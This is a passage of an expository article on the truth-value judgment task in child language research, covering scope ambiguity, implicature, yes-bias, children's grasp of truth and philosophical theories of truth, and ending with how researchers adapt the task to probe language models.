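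Viau and colleagues thought the children had got used to the inverse reading. To test this, they first gave other children "Not every horse jumped over the fence", which has only the "not all" reading. The children accepted both this sentence and the ambiguous one that followed 80% of the time. However, hearing "not every horse" may also make a child wonder whether all the horses will make it over the fence.

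Gualmini and colleagues offer a competing explanation. As Di Bacco, Tieu and colleagues (2017) summarize it, listeners take a sentence to be an answer to some question, and children and adults differ in which question they have in mind. This question, which linguists call the *question under discussion*, need not be spoken aloud. When Gualmini designed stories to raise the question of whether everything had succeeded, acceptance rose to 90% for sentences that fully answered it and 50% for those that didn't.

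### A response as a choice of what to say

*When pragmatics matters more for truth-value judgments* builds these ideas into a mathematical model in which a participant says yes if the sentence would be a better way to tell someone else what happened than saying nothing. The model replaces the linking assumption with something closer to a decision about what to say.

The calculation has four steps. The first models an imaginary *literal listener*, who hears the sentence with its reading already fixed and treats every outcome that fits that reading as equally likely. With two horses, the "not all" reading leaves zero or one successful jump, each with a probability of 1/2. The "none" reading leaves only zero. If the speaker says nothing, the listener assigns a probability of 1/3 each to zero, one and two jumps.

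The next part of the model is a speaker who knows the outcome and has a reading and a question in mind. She either says the sentence or stays silent, with probabilities proportional to each option's chance of leading the literal listener to the right answer. Suppose one horse jumped, the question is "How many horses jumped?" and she intends the "not all" reading. The listener has a 1/2 chance of answering correctly if she says the sentence and a 1/3 chance if she stays silent, so the probability that she says it is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6.

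The same calculation for the three questions in the model gives these probabilities of using the sentence:

| Question | Reading | No horse jumped | One horse jumped | Both jumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many jumped? | Not all | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| How many jumped? | None | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Did all of them jump? | Not all | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Did all of them jump? | None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
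| Did none of them jump? | Not all | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Did none of them jump? | None | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The third step is a more sophisticated listener, who doesn't know the outcome, the reading or the question. He works backward from what the speaker says, using Bayes' rule and his expectations about horses. Suppose he thinks each horse has only a 10% chance of clearing the fence. Before hearing anything, he gives zero, one and two jumps probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. If all readings and questions are equally likely, the sentence changes his probability for exactly one jump to

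(0.37 × 0.18) / (0.65 × 0.81 + 0.37 × 0.18 + 0.07 × 0.01) ≈ 0.11.

Silence, for which the averages are 0.35, 0.63 and 0.93, changes it to about 0.28.

Finally, the participant, who has seen one horse jump, compares these two numbers. She endorses the sentence with probability 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.28), which is 0.29 when calculated from the unrounded values. The sentence is a poor choice because it would make the listener think that neither horse had jumped. If each horse instead has a 90% chance of jumping, the sentence usefully tells a listener who expected both to succeed that at least one didn't. The listener's probability for exactly one jump is then 0.51 after the sentence and 0.13 after silence, so endorsement rises to 0.80.

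The other factors have smaller effects. Endorsement is 0.38 when the likeliest question is "Did none of them jump?" and 0.63 when it is "Did all of them jump?" Raising the prior probability of the "not all" reading from 0.1 to 0.9 raises endorsement only from 0.42 to 0.57. When the listener expects success and the likely question is whether all the horses jumped, the same change shifts endorsement by just 0.002, and it stays at about 0.91. *When pragmatics matters more for truth-value judgments* therefore attributes children's refusals more to their expectations about the story and the conversation than to trouble with the "not all" reading.

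That conclusion depends partly on an unusual feature of the model, which lets the speaker use a sentence on a reading that makes it false. If one horse jumped and the question is whether all of them did, the speaker is just as willing to use the sentence on its false "none" reading as on its true "not all" reading, because "none of them did" still gives the listener the right answer, no. If the speaker could use only true readings, endorsement in the supportive setting would rise from 0.79 to 0.91 as the "not all" reading became more available. The reading would then no longer be almost irrelevant, though the conversation would still matter a great deal.

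The model also does not rule out that children rarely accept the sentence because they have trouble with the inverse ("not all") reading. When the listener expects the horses to fail and all three questions are equally likely, the formulas give an endorsement rate of 0.17 if that reading has a probability of 0.1, and 0.42 if it has a probability of 0.9. The children's rate of 15% is much closer to the first. But the model does show that a child's "no" is not enough to conclude that she lacks the reading, because she might have it and still find the sentence unhelpful.

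Adults behave similarly with a different sentence. In a 2003 study by Musolino and Lidz, adults judged "Two horses didn't jump over the fence" when one of two horses had jumped. The sentence is true on its inverse reading, that it isn't the case that two horses jumped, but adults accepted it only 27.5% of the time. Adding "Two horses jumped over the rock, but" to the start raised acceptance to 92.5%. When two of four horses jumped, the surface reading, that two horses didn't jump, was true, and adults always accepted the sentence. The model reproduces that last result only if it includes the assumptions that adults rarely use the inverse reading and that they take "two" to mean exactly two. So even in this model, both the reading and the conversation affect the answer.

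### Some of the carrots

Suppose a mouse picks up all five carrots and a puppet says, "The mouse picked up some of the carrots." The puppet's sentence is literally true, but it suggests that the mouse left some behind. Linguists call such a suggestion an *implicature*. A listener works it out by assuming that a speaker who knew the mouse had picked up all the carrots would have said so.

In *Pragmatic tolerance*, Katsos and Bishop (2011) showed animations of such events to 20 children aged five and six and 20 adults. A cartoon character, Mr. Caveman, answered questions about each event, and the participants helped him learn English by telling him whether he was right. Every adult objected to "some" when the mouse had taken all the carrots. The children objected only 26% of the time, although they almost always judged plainly true or false sentences correctly. They objected about as rarely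 (31%) when a dog painted a triangle and a heart and Mr. Caveman mentioned only the triangle, so their failure to object wasn't limited to "some".

Earlier researchers had concluded from such results that children don't notice when a speaker says too little. Katsos and Bishop suspected that children do notice but don't consider it bad enough to call the speaker wrong. They repeated the experiment with 18 other children, who could now reward Mr. Caveman with a small, big or huge strawberry. If the children hadn't noticed anything, they should have given him the huge one when he said too little. But 16 of the 18 consistently gave him the big one, as all the adults did, and the other two mostly gave him the small one. The children saved the huge strawberry for sentences that were both true and informative, and gave the small one for false sentences.

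With only two responses available, a child who finds a sentence true but unsatisfactory has to either accept or reject it. Most of the children accepted such sentences, while the adults rejected them. The adults therefore depart from the linking assumption here, since they object to a sentence that is literally true. Some adults resisted the choice. Of their objections to "some", 12% were indirect, such as "yes, he picked up all of them", as were 33% of their objections to sentences that left something out.

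The children's choice of strawberry doesn't show that they worked out the implicature. A child might notice that Mr. Caveman could have said more without concluding that he meant "not all", and Katsos and Bishop claim only that the children noticed. They also used different children for the two tests, so they didn't observe the same child saying "right" and then choosing the middle strawberry. Still, the materials were identical and the difference in results was very large.

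Partly false sentences cause similar trouble. In *Assessing Truth and Speaker Knowledge When Utterances Are Not Maximally True*, Simon-Pearson and Syrett (2018) told children aged three to six a story in which all the red dinosaurs but only some of the green ones went to a bookstore. A puppet said that the red dinosaurs went to the bookstore and the green dinosaurs went there too. The children rejected such sentences 52% of the time. That rate is near chance, but they were clearly paying attention, because they rejected 88% of the sentences whose second half was entirely false. Adults rejected the partly true sentences 43% of the time. When the puppet said "green dinosaurs" without "the", the adults' rate fell to 14%, while the children's was 58%.

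Simon-Pearson and Syrett also let participants award one of three stars for how much the puppet knew. Both children and adults used the middle star. Simon-Pearson and Syrett suggest that without a middle option, children may lean towards accepting a speaker's claim and adults towards rejecting it. But the stars rated the puppet's knowledge, so they don't directly measure how true participants thought the sentence was.

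A scale may also be less sensitive to who is speaking. *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations* reports that social setting affected people's tolerance of sentences like the one about the carrots when they chose between two responses, but not when they used a graded scale. This would make sense if people agree on how good the sentence is but differ in where they draw the line between right and wrong.

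### Saying yes, and hints from the experimenter

A child may also say yes without considering the sentence much. In *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, an experimenter asked toddlers whether they had peeked at something they weren't supposed to look at. As many as 40% of those who hadn't peeked said they had. The study attributes this to a bias towards saying yes and cites Fritzley and colleagues' suggestion that children this young may say yes to a "did you" question to confirm that they remember the rule.

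Older children have the problem too. *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* asked children aged four to seven four warm-up questions, some of which called for yes and others for no, and excluded 21 of 83 children for giving the same answer to all of them. Including these children changed the effects of age but not the main pattern of results. Even adults verify true statements faster and more accurately than false ones, which Gordon mentions as a reason to expect a similar tendency in children.

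Whether the bias makes a child look better or worse depends on the correct answer. The correct answer about the farmers is yes, so a child who agrees with everything would seem to have mastered "every". With the Smurf and his hamburger, where the correct answer is no, she would seem to lack Principle C. This is another reason to use true and false sentences in equal numbers. (A child might also say yes because she trusts the speaker, whatever happened in the story.)

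Gordon worries that children could say "no" too often, because they do so by feeding a frog a rag, which is more fun than feeding him a cookie. He recommends training trials with simple sentences to find out whether a child favors one response and to get the child used to giving both before the test. Crain and Thornton instead mixed many true and false sentences into the test itself.

The wording of a question can also bias children's answers. *Cake or broccoli?* reports that young children tend to choose the last of two spoken options. An experimenter who always asks "Was Kermit right or wrong?" could therefore get too many answers of "wrong", and might do better to vary the order.

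An experimenter can also give hints without meaning to. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by the people around him. A child might notice a change in the experimenter's face or voice, or follow her gaze to the animal that makes the sentence true. In a laboratory, the test can be run by someone who doesn't know the correct answers, or the experimenter can stay out of sight. Gordon thinks such measures would bore or frighten small children. He advises experimenters to practice the odd sentences until they sound as fluent as the ordinary ones, and to look at the child rather than the toys while waiting for an answer. Katsos and Bishop recorded Mr. Caveman's sentences in advance so that his voice would be the same for every child.

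Follow-up questions can act as hints too. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, preschoolers guess which of two cups hides a sticker and then hear a neutral question about their guess. They tend to change their guess when the questioner knows where the sticker is, presumably because they think she would have praised a correct one. In *Japanese and Canadian Children's Beliefs about Child and Adult Knowledge*, the experimenters asked a follow-up question after every yes and every no, which gave children less reason to take the question as a sign of error.

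### Designing a fair test

A fair test of the farmer sentence would need to vary plausible dissent and the prominence of the spare donkey separately. In half the stories, one farmer would nearly go home without feeding a donkey. The experimenter would draw attention to the spare donkey in half of those stories and half of the others, as Gordon proposed doing with the cider. If children's answers depend on plausible dissent, they should accept the sentence whenever a farmer nearly went home, even after looking at the spare donkey. If their answers depend on prominence, they should wrongly reject the sentence mainly when the experimenter points the donkey out.

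Each kind of story also needs a version in which one farmer feeds nothing, so that a child who always says yes gets half the answers wrong. Offering three rewards would show whether a child considers the sentence false or just a strange summary of the story. When she rejects the sentence, the experimenter should ask what really happened, since a child who mentions the spare donkey has made a different mistake from one who has lost track of the farmers.

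These requirements can conflict. Pointing out the donkey might suggest to the child that it is important, which is the effect under study but would be a flaw in a test of whether she understands "every". For such a test, Gordon recommends keeping distracting objects to a minimum and giving the child a sensible reason to say no. He warns that experimenters who include distractions to learn how children interpret sentences under less favorable conditions should not conclude from the children's errors that they lack the rule.

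Such a test would also be long for one child. Four kinds of story, each with a true and a false version, make eight trials. Two examples of each version make 16, close to Gordon's limit of about 20. With longer stories, he suggests halving the number. The experimenter could then give different stories to separate groups of children, matched for age and sex. If every child hears all the stories, she should give half the children the opposite order and compare the groups. If order makes a difference, Gordon advises analyzing only the first half of each child's session.

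## Do children judge truth as a match with the situation?

Even a carefully designed truth-value judgment task relies on the child having some notion of truth. Gordon assumes only that the child has "some conception" of truth as a match between what someone says and the situation they are talking about.

Gordon's assumption has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the child responds one way when a sentence matches the situation and another way when it doesn't. On the strong reading, she has a concept of truth that she applies to sentences. She can think about the lion ("The lion was inside the box") and also about Kermit's words ("What Kermit said is true").

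The task requires only slightly more than the weak reading. The child has to work out what Kermit's sentence means, compare it with what happened, and use the result to choose between the cookie and the rag. To choose, she has to understand the instruction, which usually contains the word "true" or "right". But a few practice trials could teach her when to give the cookie and when to give the rag, even if she couldn't explain what "true" means.

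At least the weak reading is needed, though. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, mention vervet and rhesus monkeys, which respond less to a caller that has repeatedly given misleading calls. The monkeys may simply have learned to ignore that caller, without treating any particular call as false. A child who did the same would start ignoring Kermit after a few mistakes, whatever he said next. Crain and McKee's children accepted most of the sentences like the lion one and rejected most of those like the Smurf one, so they must have been responding to the sentences.

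### Toddlers who correct adults

Children notice mismatches between statements and situations well before they are old enough for the task. If an adult shows a two-year-old an apple and says "This is a biscuit", the child may well answer "No, apple." In *Origins of verbal logic*, Pea (1982) found that two- and three-year-olds spontaneously corrected false statements and affirmed true ones. He concluded that they know the rules of correspondence between language and reality. Philosophers call these rules *truth conditions*, or how things must be for a sentence to be true.

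Mascaro and Morin collect other early signs. Infants' brain activity and looking times show that they notice when someone uses the wrong word for a familiar object. One child of 21 months pointed to a cup of milk, said "Beer!", laughed, and added "Beer no!" By the age of three, children are more likely to protest at a speaker who says something false than at one who gives an order that nobody obeys. The words don't match the situation in either case, so three-year-olds seem to know that a statement is supposed to fit the facts and that a disobeyed order isn't the speaker's mistake.

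Children also remember who gets things right. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to one person who labeled things accurately and another who didn't. Children who could consistently identify who was accurate and who wasn't then preferred to learn new words from the accurate person. *Children's selective learning from others*, a review of such work, argues that children reject individual statements as well as unreliable speakers. The truth-value judgment task depends on the ability to reject individual statements, since the same puppet is right on some trials and wrong on others.

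None of this establishes the strong reading. A toddler who says "No, apple" when an adult calls an apple a biscuit has noticed that it isn't a biscuit, but she may be disagreeing with the adult without thinking about whether a sentence is true. Some early uses of "no" have nothing to do with truth, such as when a child says it to refuse a spoonful of peas.

### When "no" means "I agree"

Researchers in Toronto argued in *First Language* in 2013 that young children only agree or disagree with speakers, and learn to judge truth later. They started from an unpublished result of Alison Dewsbury's. She had asked five- and six-year-olds to put a check mark beside a sentence if it was true of a picture and an X if it wasn't. When the man in the picture had a hat, the children put a check beside both "The man has a hat" and "The man has no hat". When he had no hat, they put an X beside both.

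The Toronto researchers' explanation was that English speakers often agree with a negative statement by saying "no". If someone says "It's not raining", a listener can agree with "No, it's not" or disagree with "Yes, it is." A child who answers like this will seem to get every affirmative sentence right and every negative sentence wrong. The possible responses for a picture of a green apple are as follows.

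| Sentence | "Yes" means the sentence is true | "Yes" and "no" are used as in conversation | Reward for a correct speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple is green | Yes | Yes | Sticker |
| The apple is red | No | No | No sticker |
| The apple is not red | Yes | No ("No, it's not") | Sticker |
| The apple is not green | No | Yes ("Yes, it is") | No sticker |

In their first study, they showed pictures like this to 48 children, 16 in each of three groups with average ages of about four and a half, six and a half, and eight and a half. They asked questions such as "Does the picture show that the apple is not red?" All three groups answered almost perfectly when the sentence was affirmative, but only the oldest group did better than chance when it was negative. The younger children did worse than chance, so they were consistently using "yes" and "no" in some other way rather than guessing.

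The same children also chose between two pictures when asked, for example, "Which picture shows the apple is not green?" Children of all ages nearly always chose correctly, so they understood "not", and their wrong answers must have another explanation.

In the second study, the experimenters told 24 four-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds that a monkey puppet was learning to talk and sometimes made mistakes. The monkey was shy, so he whispered to the experimenter, who repeated what he had said to the children. They gave him a sticker if he had said it right and told him "No sticker, monkey" if he had said it wrong. Both age groups did better than chance on every type of sentence, true and false, affirmative and negative. The four-year-olds had the same average age as the youngest children in the first study, so age doesn't explain why they did better.

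The Toronto researchers concluded that young children can tell whether a speaker has said the right thing but lack the concepts of truth and falsity, or at least don't apply them. In their view, judging truth means considering a sentence apart from the person who said it, and children probably learn to do this as they learn to deal with writing.

The first study doesn't show that much. "No, it's not red" is an ordinary and correct thing to say about a green apple. The younger children may have known that the sentence was true and still answered "no" because they thought the adult was asking about the apple. The eight-year-olds may only have been better at noticing that "Does the picture show that…" calls for a "yes". Four-year-olds could therefore fail this test even if they have the concept of truth. They could also pass the test with the monkey without having that concept.

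The second study also differed from the first in having a speaker who made mistakes, a different question and a sticker, any of which might have helped. A sticker doesn't depend on how English uses "yes" and "no", but Dewsbury's check marks didn't either, and her children still reversed their answers, though they may have treated the check as a written "yes". One way to separate the possibilities would be to keep the monkey and ask "Was Monkey right?" instead of offering a sticker. Another would be to repeat the first study in Japanese, where a speaker normally agrees with a negative question using the word for "yes". If the children are agreeing and disagreeing, Japanese four-year-olds should appear to judge truth correctly.

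Negative sentences are also difficult for other reasons. Peter Wason showed in 1959 that adults find true negatives the hardest of the four types to judge, followed by false negatives, false affirmatives and true affirmatives. He later found that a true negative becomes easy when it points out an exception, such as the one dog in a picture of cats. *Getting to No* (Reuter, Feiman and Snedeker, 2018) tested whether young children have difficulty because they hear negatives without a suitable context. When the conversation made the sentences natural, 16 three-year-olds understood both affirmatives and negatives. Two-year-olds still failed when the experimenters mixed the two kinds together. Another group of two-year-olds succeeded when each kind came in its own block, but only if the affirmatives came first, so failure with a negative sentence can depend on the order of the trials.

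### Does it matter whether the child agrees or judges truth?

In the puppet version of the task, it usually doesn't matter whether the child thinks "That's true" or "Kermit's right". To agree with Kermit that the lion was inside the box when he stole the chickens, a child has to give Kermit's sentence a meaning and believe that things happened that way. The experimenter wants to know that meaning, and her inference about the child's grammar is the same in either case.

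The results don't undermine yes/no questions without a negative either. A child who judges truth and a child who agrees or disagrees would give the same answer to "Was the music heard by John?" But if an experimenter turned a negative sentence like "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" into a yes/no question, a child's "no" could mean "No, that's wrong" or "No, one of them didn't." The experimenter can remove the ambiguity by asking whether the puppet was right or by asking the child what really happened.

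A child can agree with what a speaker means even when his sentence is literally false. If Kermit calls the lion a tiger by mistake, a generous child might feed him the cookie because she knows what he meant. *When pragmatics matters more for truth-value judgments* suggests that a child might also withhold the cookie when Kermit says something true that she wouldn't have said herself.

The monkey's sentences are a small test of that idea. Few people would describe a red apple by saying "The apple is not green." Yet the four- and five-year-olds gave him stickers for such sentences more often than chance. When the experimenter presents the speaker as someone who makes mistakes, children this age apparently can reward a remark for being accurate even if they wouldn't have said it themselves.

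### What follows from "not true"

Mascaro and Morin used a series of hiding games to test more directly whether French children have a concept of falsity. The games relied on the fact that someone who knows a statement is false can infer that its opposite is true, whereas someone who merely considers the statement useless, or the speaker unreliable, can't infer anything from it.

In the basic game, the experimenter shows the child a coin and two closed boxes, asks the child to turn around, and pretends to hide the coin in one of them. A puppet then says, for example, "The coin is in the white box." The experimenter says that this isn't true and asks where the coin is. A child who understands should choose the other box, while a child who just ignores the puppet should guess.

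In later games, the experimenter said instead that the puppet was "mistaken", or introduced a second puppet who thought the first one was mistaken. The experimenter then said whether the second puppet was right.

| Age | What the child learned about the first puppet's claim | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | It's not true | 3 of 13 children |
| 3 | It's not true | 23 of 32 children |
| 3 | The puppet is mistaken | 86% |
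| 4 | Another puppet thinks it's mistaken, and is right | 81% |
| 4 | Another puppet thinks it's mistaken, but is mistaken | 73% |
| 5 | Another puppet thinks it's mistaken, and is right | 87% |
| 5 | Another puppet thinks it's mistaken, but is mistaken | 96% |

Ten of the 13 two-year-olds went to the box the puppet had named, even though the experimenter had just said that the claim wasn't true. They didn't have a general problem with negation, since 11 of the 13 chose the other box when the experimenter himself said "The coin is not in the red box". Perhaps they didn't yet know the word "true", or couldn't resist the puppet's suggestion.

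The three-year-olds did better than chance in both games, although only 5 of the 32 in the first game passed a standard *false-belief test*, which checks whether a child recognizes that someone can believe something untrue. Children might have taken the experimenter's comment as an order to avoid something, but Mascaro and Morin argue that they couldn't have succeeded in the second game just by hearing "mistaken" as a request to avoid the puppet. They also got similar results in versions where the puppets never touched the boxes.

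These results make it hard to argue that children acquire the concept of falsity only around the time they start school. When an experimenter told three-year-olds that a claim was false, they could use that information to learn something about the world. But they didn't have to judge for themselves whether a sentence was true or false. The Toronto researchers could still say that children only later become able to make that judgment without treating the sentence as somebody's claim.

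Three-year-olds often act as if they don't understand falsity, which is surprising if they do. They can keep trusting a misleading informant for up to ten trials in a row. Mascaro and Morin suggest that young children expect speakers to be reliable because children know little and depend on a few adults for almost everything. In Mascaro and Morin's games, the experimenter openly contradicted the puppet, and the children had more reason to believe the experimenter than the puppet.

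This trust may change what children remember. When the puppet was mistaken, three-year-olds could say which box it had touched 92% of the time, but which box it had named only 67% of the time. Mascaro and Morin treat this difference with caution because the two memory questions weren't equally simple. In earlier studies, three-year-olds who had to repeat a false statement tended to correct it. A child in a truth-value judgment task might likewise turn Kermit's false sentence into a true one and feed him the cookie. Her answer would look like a bias towards saying yes or a gap in her grammar.

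### Correspondence, coherence and deflation

Gordon describes truth as *correspondence*, meaning that a sentence is true if it matches the situation it is about. On a *coherence* theory, a sentence is true if it fits with a whole system of other statements or beliefs. *Deflationists* deny that truth has a nature to describe. Frank Ramsey argued in 1927 that "It is true that the lion was inside the box" means the same as "The lion was inside the box", so the word "true" adds nothing to the claim, though it may still be useful.

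Alfred Tarski's work is often the common ground. He required any definition of truth to imply, for each sentence, a statement of this form:

"The lion was inside the box" is true if and only if the lion was inside the box.

Correspondence theorists and deflationists can both accept every statement of this form. They disagree about whether there is anything more to explain.

For that reason, a child's choice of cookie or rag can't show which of the two theories fits her. A correspondence theorist would say that she compared Kermit's sentence with the event and found a match. A deflationist would say that she understood the sentence and checked whether the lion was inside the box. Both descriptions predict the same response on every trial. Mascaro and Morin didn't choose among the theories for their experiments either. They argue that the theories share a way of evaluating how a representation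 relates to what it is supposed to represent, and that this is what matters for the children's performance.

Coherence looks easier to test, but the test depends on whose beliefs count. Suppose Kermit sees the lion go into the box and then leaves, and the lion comes out while he is away. Kermit returns and says, "The lion is inside the box." His statement fits everything he knows, so a child who judged truth by coherence with the speaker's beliefs would accept it, while a child who judged by correspondence would reject it. A coherence theorist can reply that the relevant beliefs include the child's own. The child saw the lion come out, so she should reject the statement on this theory too, because it conflicts with what she believes.

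Another test could show what children compare Kermit's sentence with. In Crain and McKee's procedure, an adult acts out the event with toys and also describes it, so the child can check the sentence against either the toys or the description. These normally agree, but an experimenter could have the narrator say that the lion was inside the box while the toy lion stood outside. Children who went by the narrator would be checking whether two speakers agreed, rather than whether the sentence matched the situation. Because young children trust adults so much, it isn't obvious whether they would go by the narrator or the toys.

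In Mascaro and Morin's games, the children had only statements to reason from. The coin was in a bag under the table, the boxes stayed closed, and nobody told the children afterwards where the coin was. A choice counted as "correct" if it followed from what the experimenter had said. So the games show that children can reason about how a statement relates to a reality they can't see, but they can't show that children compare statements with a situation in front of them. The truth-value judgment task tests that more directly.

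### Noticing a contradiction

If children judged truth by coherence, they would need to notice when statements conflict. That seems harder for them than noticing that a statement doesn't fit what they see. A child who hears "This is a biscuit" while looking at an apple can compare the statement with the apple. To recognize a contradiction, she has to keep two claims in mind and realize that no situation could make both true.

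The best-known evidence that children are late to recognize when a statement's truth doesn't depend on the situation is a 1975 study by Daniel Osherson and Ellen Markman. They hid a poker chip in a closed hand and made statements about it that were true or false whatever its color, such as that it was green and not green. Young schoolchildren often wanted to see the chip before answering. They tried to compare the statement with the situation, as they would with an ordinary statement.

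The age depends on the test. By 1988, psychologists were reporting that even four-year-olds can detect an inconsistency. In the game with two puppets, 12 of the 26 four-year-olds and 9 of the 12 five-year-olds were right on all four trials, two of each kind. Mascaro and Morin interpret success as understanding that two judgments of falsity cancel out, so that if it's false that a claim is false, the claim is true. A child could also succeed by reasoning more simply that when two puppets disagree about the coin, one of them must be right, so if the second is mistaken, she should go with the first, though even that involves some grasp of contradiction.

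Children correct false labels at two, but clear signs that they grasp contradictions appear around four or later. This order supports the view that children first judge statements by comparing them with the situation. It doesn't prove it, because a coherence theorist can say that a toddler who hears an apple called a "biscuit" compares the word with her own belief that the thing is an apple. But coherence with what she has just seen is almost the same as correspondence, and experimenters can assume correspondence without losing anything.

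### What adults count as true

Adults aren't a perfectly clear standard either. In the 1930s, the philosopher Arne Næss asked Norwegians without philosophical training what true statements have in common. Their answers varied so much that he thought no philosophical theory could count as the common-sense view.

Adults also don't always sort sentences into true and false. Simon-Pearson and Syrett cite a 2015 study by Križ and Chemla on sentences about a group, such as "The circles are blue", when only some members fit the description. Adults considered such sentences "not completely false". Preliminary results with French-speaking four-year-olds suggested that they considered similar sentences "not true". These findings are compatible because a sentence can be neither wholly true nor wholly false. But an experimenter who asked only "Is it true?" or only "Is it false?" might conclude that one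 group accepted the sentence and the other rejected it.

Researchers have also tested different prompts on adults and found that some made the answers depend much more on pragmatic factors than others did. The response options did not affect the results, although a graded scale needed fewer participants. Because the wording can affect answers, experimenters who compare children with adults should ask both groups the same question. If children judge whether a puppet "said it right" and adults judge whether a sentence is "true", a difference between the groups might come from the question.

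Some philosophers go further and deny that sentences of ordinary language are true or false. They think only the thoughts people express with them are. One of their reasons is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. If these philosophers are right, a child who thinks "Kermit's right" rather than "Kermit's sentence is true" isn't missing anything that adults understand.

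### Two unknowns in every answer

Gordon's assumption lets an experimenter use truth to find out about meaning. In philosophy, Donald Davidson likewise proposed to take truth for granted and use it to discover what a speaker's sentences mean. This reversed the approach of Tarski, who had assumed that we know what sentences mean and used this to define truth for a language.

He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a language he doesn't know at all. The interpreter can sometimes tell that the speaker *holds* a sentence *true*, that is, accepts it, without knowing what it means. If she accepts a certain sentence whenever it's raining and rejects it when it isn't, the sentence may mean "It's raining." But her acceptance depends on both what the sentence means and what she believes. She might accept a sentence that means "It's snowing" because she has mistaken rain for snow. The interpreter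 could work out the meaning from her beliefs, or her beliefs from the meaning, but he starts out knowing neither.

Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly right about the world, as judged by the interpreter. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*. It allows for mistakes, but it prevents the interpreter from explaining every puzzling answer by attributing a strange belief to the speaker.

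An experimenter faces the same problem when a child rejects "When he stole the chickens, the lion was inside the box" by feeding Kermit the rag. The child may have a rule against letting "he" refer to the lion, or she may allow it but believe that the lion had left the box by then. The truth-value judgment task controls what the child believes by having her watch the story just before she judges the sentence. She and the experimenter should then agree about what happened, so the experimenter can attribute an unexpected answer to the meaning she gave the sentence.

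The task also depends on charity from the child. Thornton's 2017 chapter, which lists Davidson's essay among its references, explains that researchers created the task to test whether children know constraints on meaning and whether they can get both meanings of an ambiguous sentence. For either purpose, the child has to look for a reading on which Kermit is right before she says no. Three-year-olds' trust, which makes them so easy to mislead, helps here by giving them a reason to look for the true reading, but it is harmful if it leads them to change the story or the sentence to make Kermit right.

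The experimenter can ask a follow-up question to find out what the child believes, but then has to interpret the answer too. If the child explains that "the lion was outside", the experimenter assumes that the child means the same things by "lion" and "outside" as adults do. Davidson thought an interpreter could justify such assumptions only by finding an interpretation that made sense of a large number of the speaker's sentences together. A child who gives 20 answers in a session supplies far fewer than he had in mind. The experimenter therefore has to assume that the child already understands nearly all the words in the test sentence, and use the answers to learn about the one construction in doubt.

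## How is the task rebuilt for a language model?

To run a truth-value judgment task on a language model, a researcher has to replace the toys, the puppet and the cookie with text and numbers. Gordon defined the task as judging whether a statement fits a situation, which doesn't require toys or a child, and Schouten and colleagues started from that definition.

In their version, the situation becomes one or more sentences called *premises*, and Kermit's remark becomes a further sentence called the *hypothesis*. (Both names come from research on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.)

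| Part of the task | With a child | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Toys, a picture or a story | Premises in the text |
| Test sentence | The puppet's remark or a yes/no question | The hypothesis |
| Speaker | A puppet who sometimes makes mistakes | Nobody in particular |
| Response | Cookie or rag, yes or no | The model's words, their probabilities, or a probe's output |

Researchers have the most choice over the response. They can ask the model whether the hypothesis is correct and read its reply, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to "correct" and "incorrect" as the next word. They can also apply a probe to the model's activations, as Schouten and colleagues did.

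These methods differ in whether the researcher can tell that an answer is unusable. A child may feed Kermit both the cookie and the rag, or do nothing. Gordon excludes such responses and suggests dropping a child if fewer than about 75% of the child's answers are usable. A model's written reply can also fail to answer the question. A probe returns a number for any input, even a string of random letters, so the researcher gets no warning when something has gone wrong.

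Some practical problems of testing children disappear. A model doesn't get tired or bored, so a researcher can run thousands of items through it and start afresh each time. But there are very few subjects. Schouten and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), and two versions of OLMo, with and without extra training to follow instructions. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Gordon recommends analyzing results both by child and by item, to check that they would carry over to other children and sentences. With four models from two families, only the analysis by item is very informative.

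### Daylight in New York

Schouten and colleagues built their first set of items from EntailmentBank, a dataset of statements that support one another, and from the school science questions it is based on. One item looks like this.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | In New York, the shortest period of daylight occurs during? (A) December (B) June |
| First premise | The statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere." is correct. |
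| Second premise | The statement "December is during the winter for New York." is correct. |
| Hypothesis | Answering the question with "(B) June" is correct. |

Here the premises contradict the hypothesis. If the hypothesis instead gives December as the answer, the premises support it. Schouten and colleagues count this as *entailment*, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premises are. It is not strictly entailment, because the reader also has to know that days are shortest in winter.

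They then vary the item by replacing "correct" with "incorrect", which turns an affirmed premise or hypothesis into a denied one. Another version has no premises, which shows how the model treats the hypothesis on its own.

Two further versions contain premises that should not affect the answer. In one, the premises are statements that the makers of EntailmentBank considered possibly relevant to the question but didn't use. In the other, random letters replace the letters of each word. For a question about tree trunks, "Providing support is a kind of function" becomes "Oyniagdvm esmktbg qo i idpv eg ptmxrqog". A subject who judges only the truth of the test sentence should ignore these premises, just like the spare donkey in the farmers' picture.

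Each hypothesis goes through the model twice, once ending in "correct" and once in "incorrect". If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities of truth that the probe returns for these two versions, the score for the hypothesis is

½ (*p*⁺ + 1 − *p*⁻).

If a probe returned 0.9 for every sentence, the score would be ½ (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.5, which favors neither answer. Gordon and Chafetz's paired questions served the same purpose with children.

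### Two pictures nobody shows

The model may already have the answer about New York from its training text, so it could judge correctly without using the premises. A child who watches a lion steal chickens can't rely on prior knowledge in this way. The second set of items is more like the child's task. These items come from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on descriptions of pictures, and a text-only model has no access to the pictures.

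The prompt first sets the scene: there is a picture A, and beside it an unrelated picture B. The premise is then `Describing picture A as: "Four children are playing in some water." is correct.` The hypothesis is `Saying (about picture A) that: "The children are wet." is correct.`

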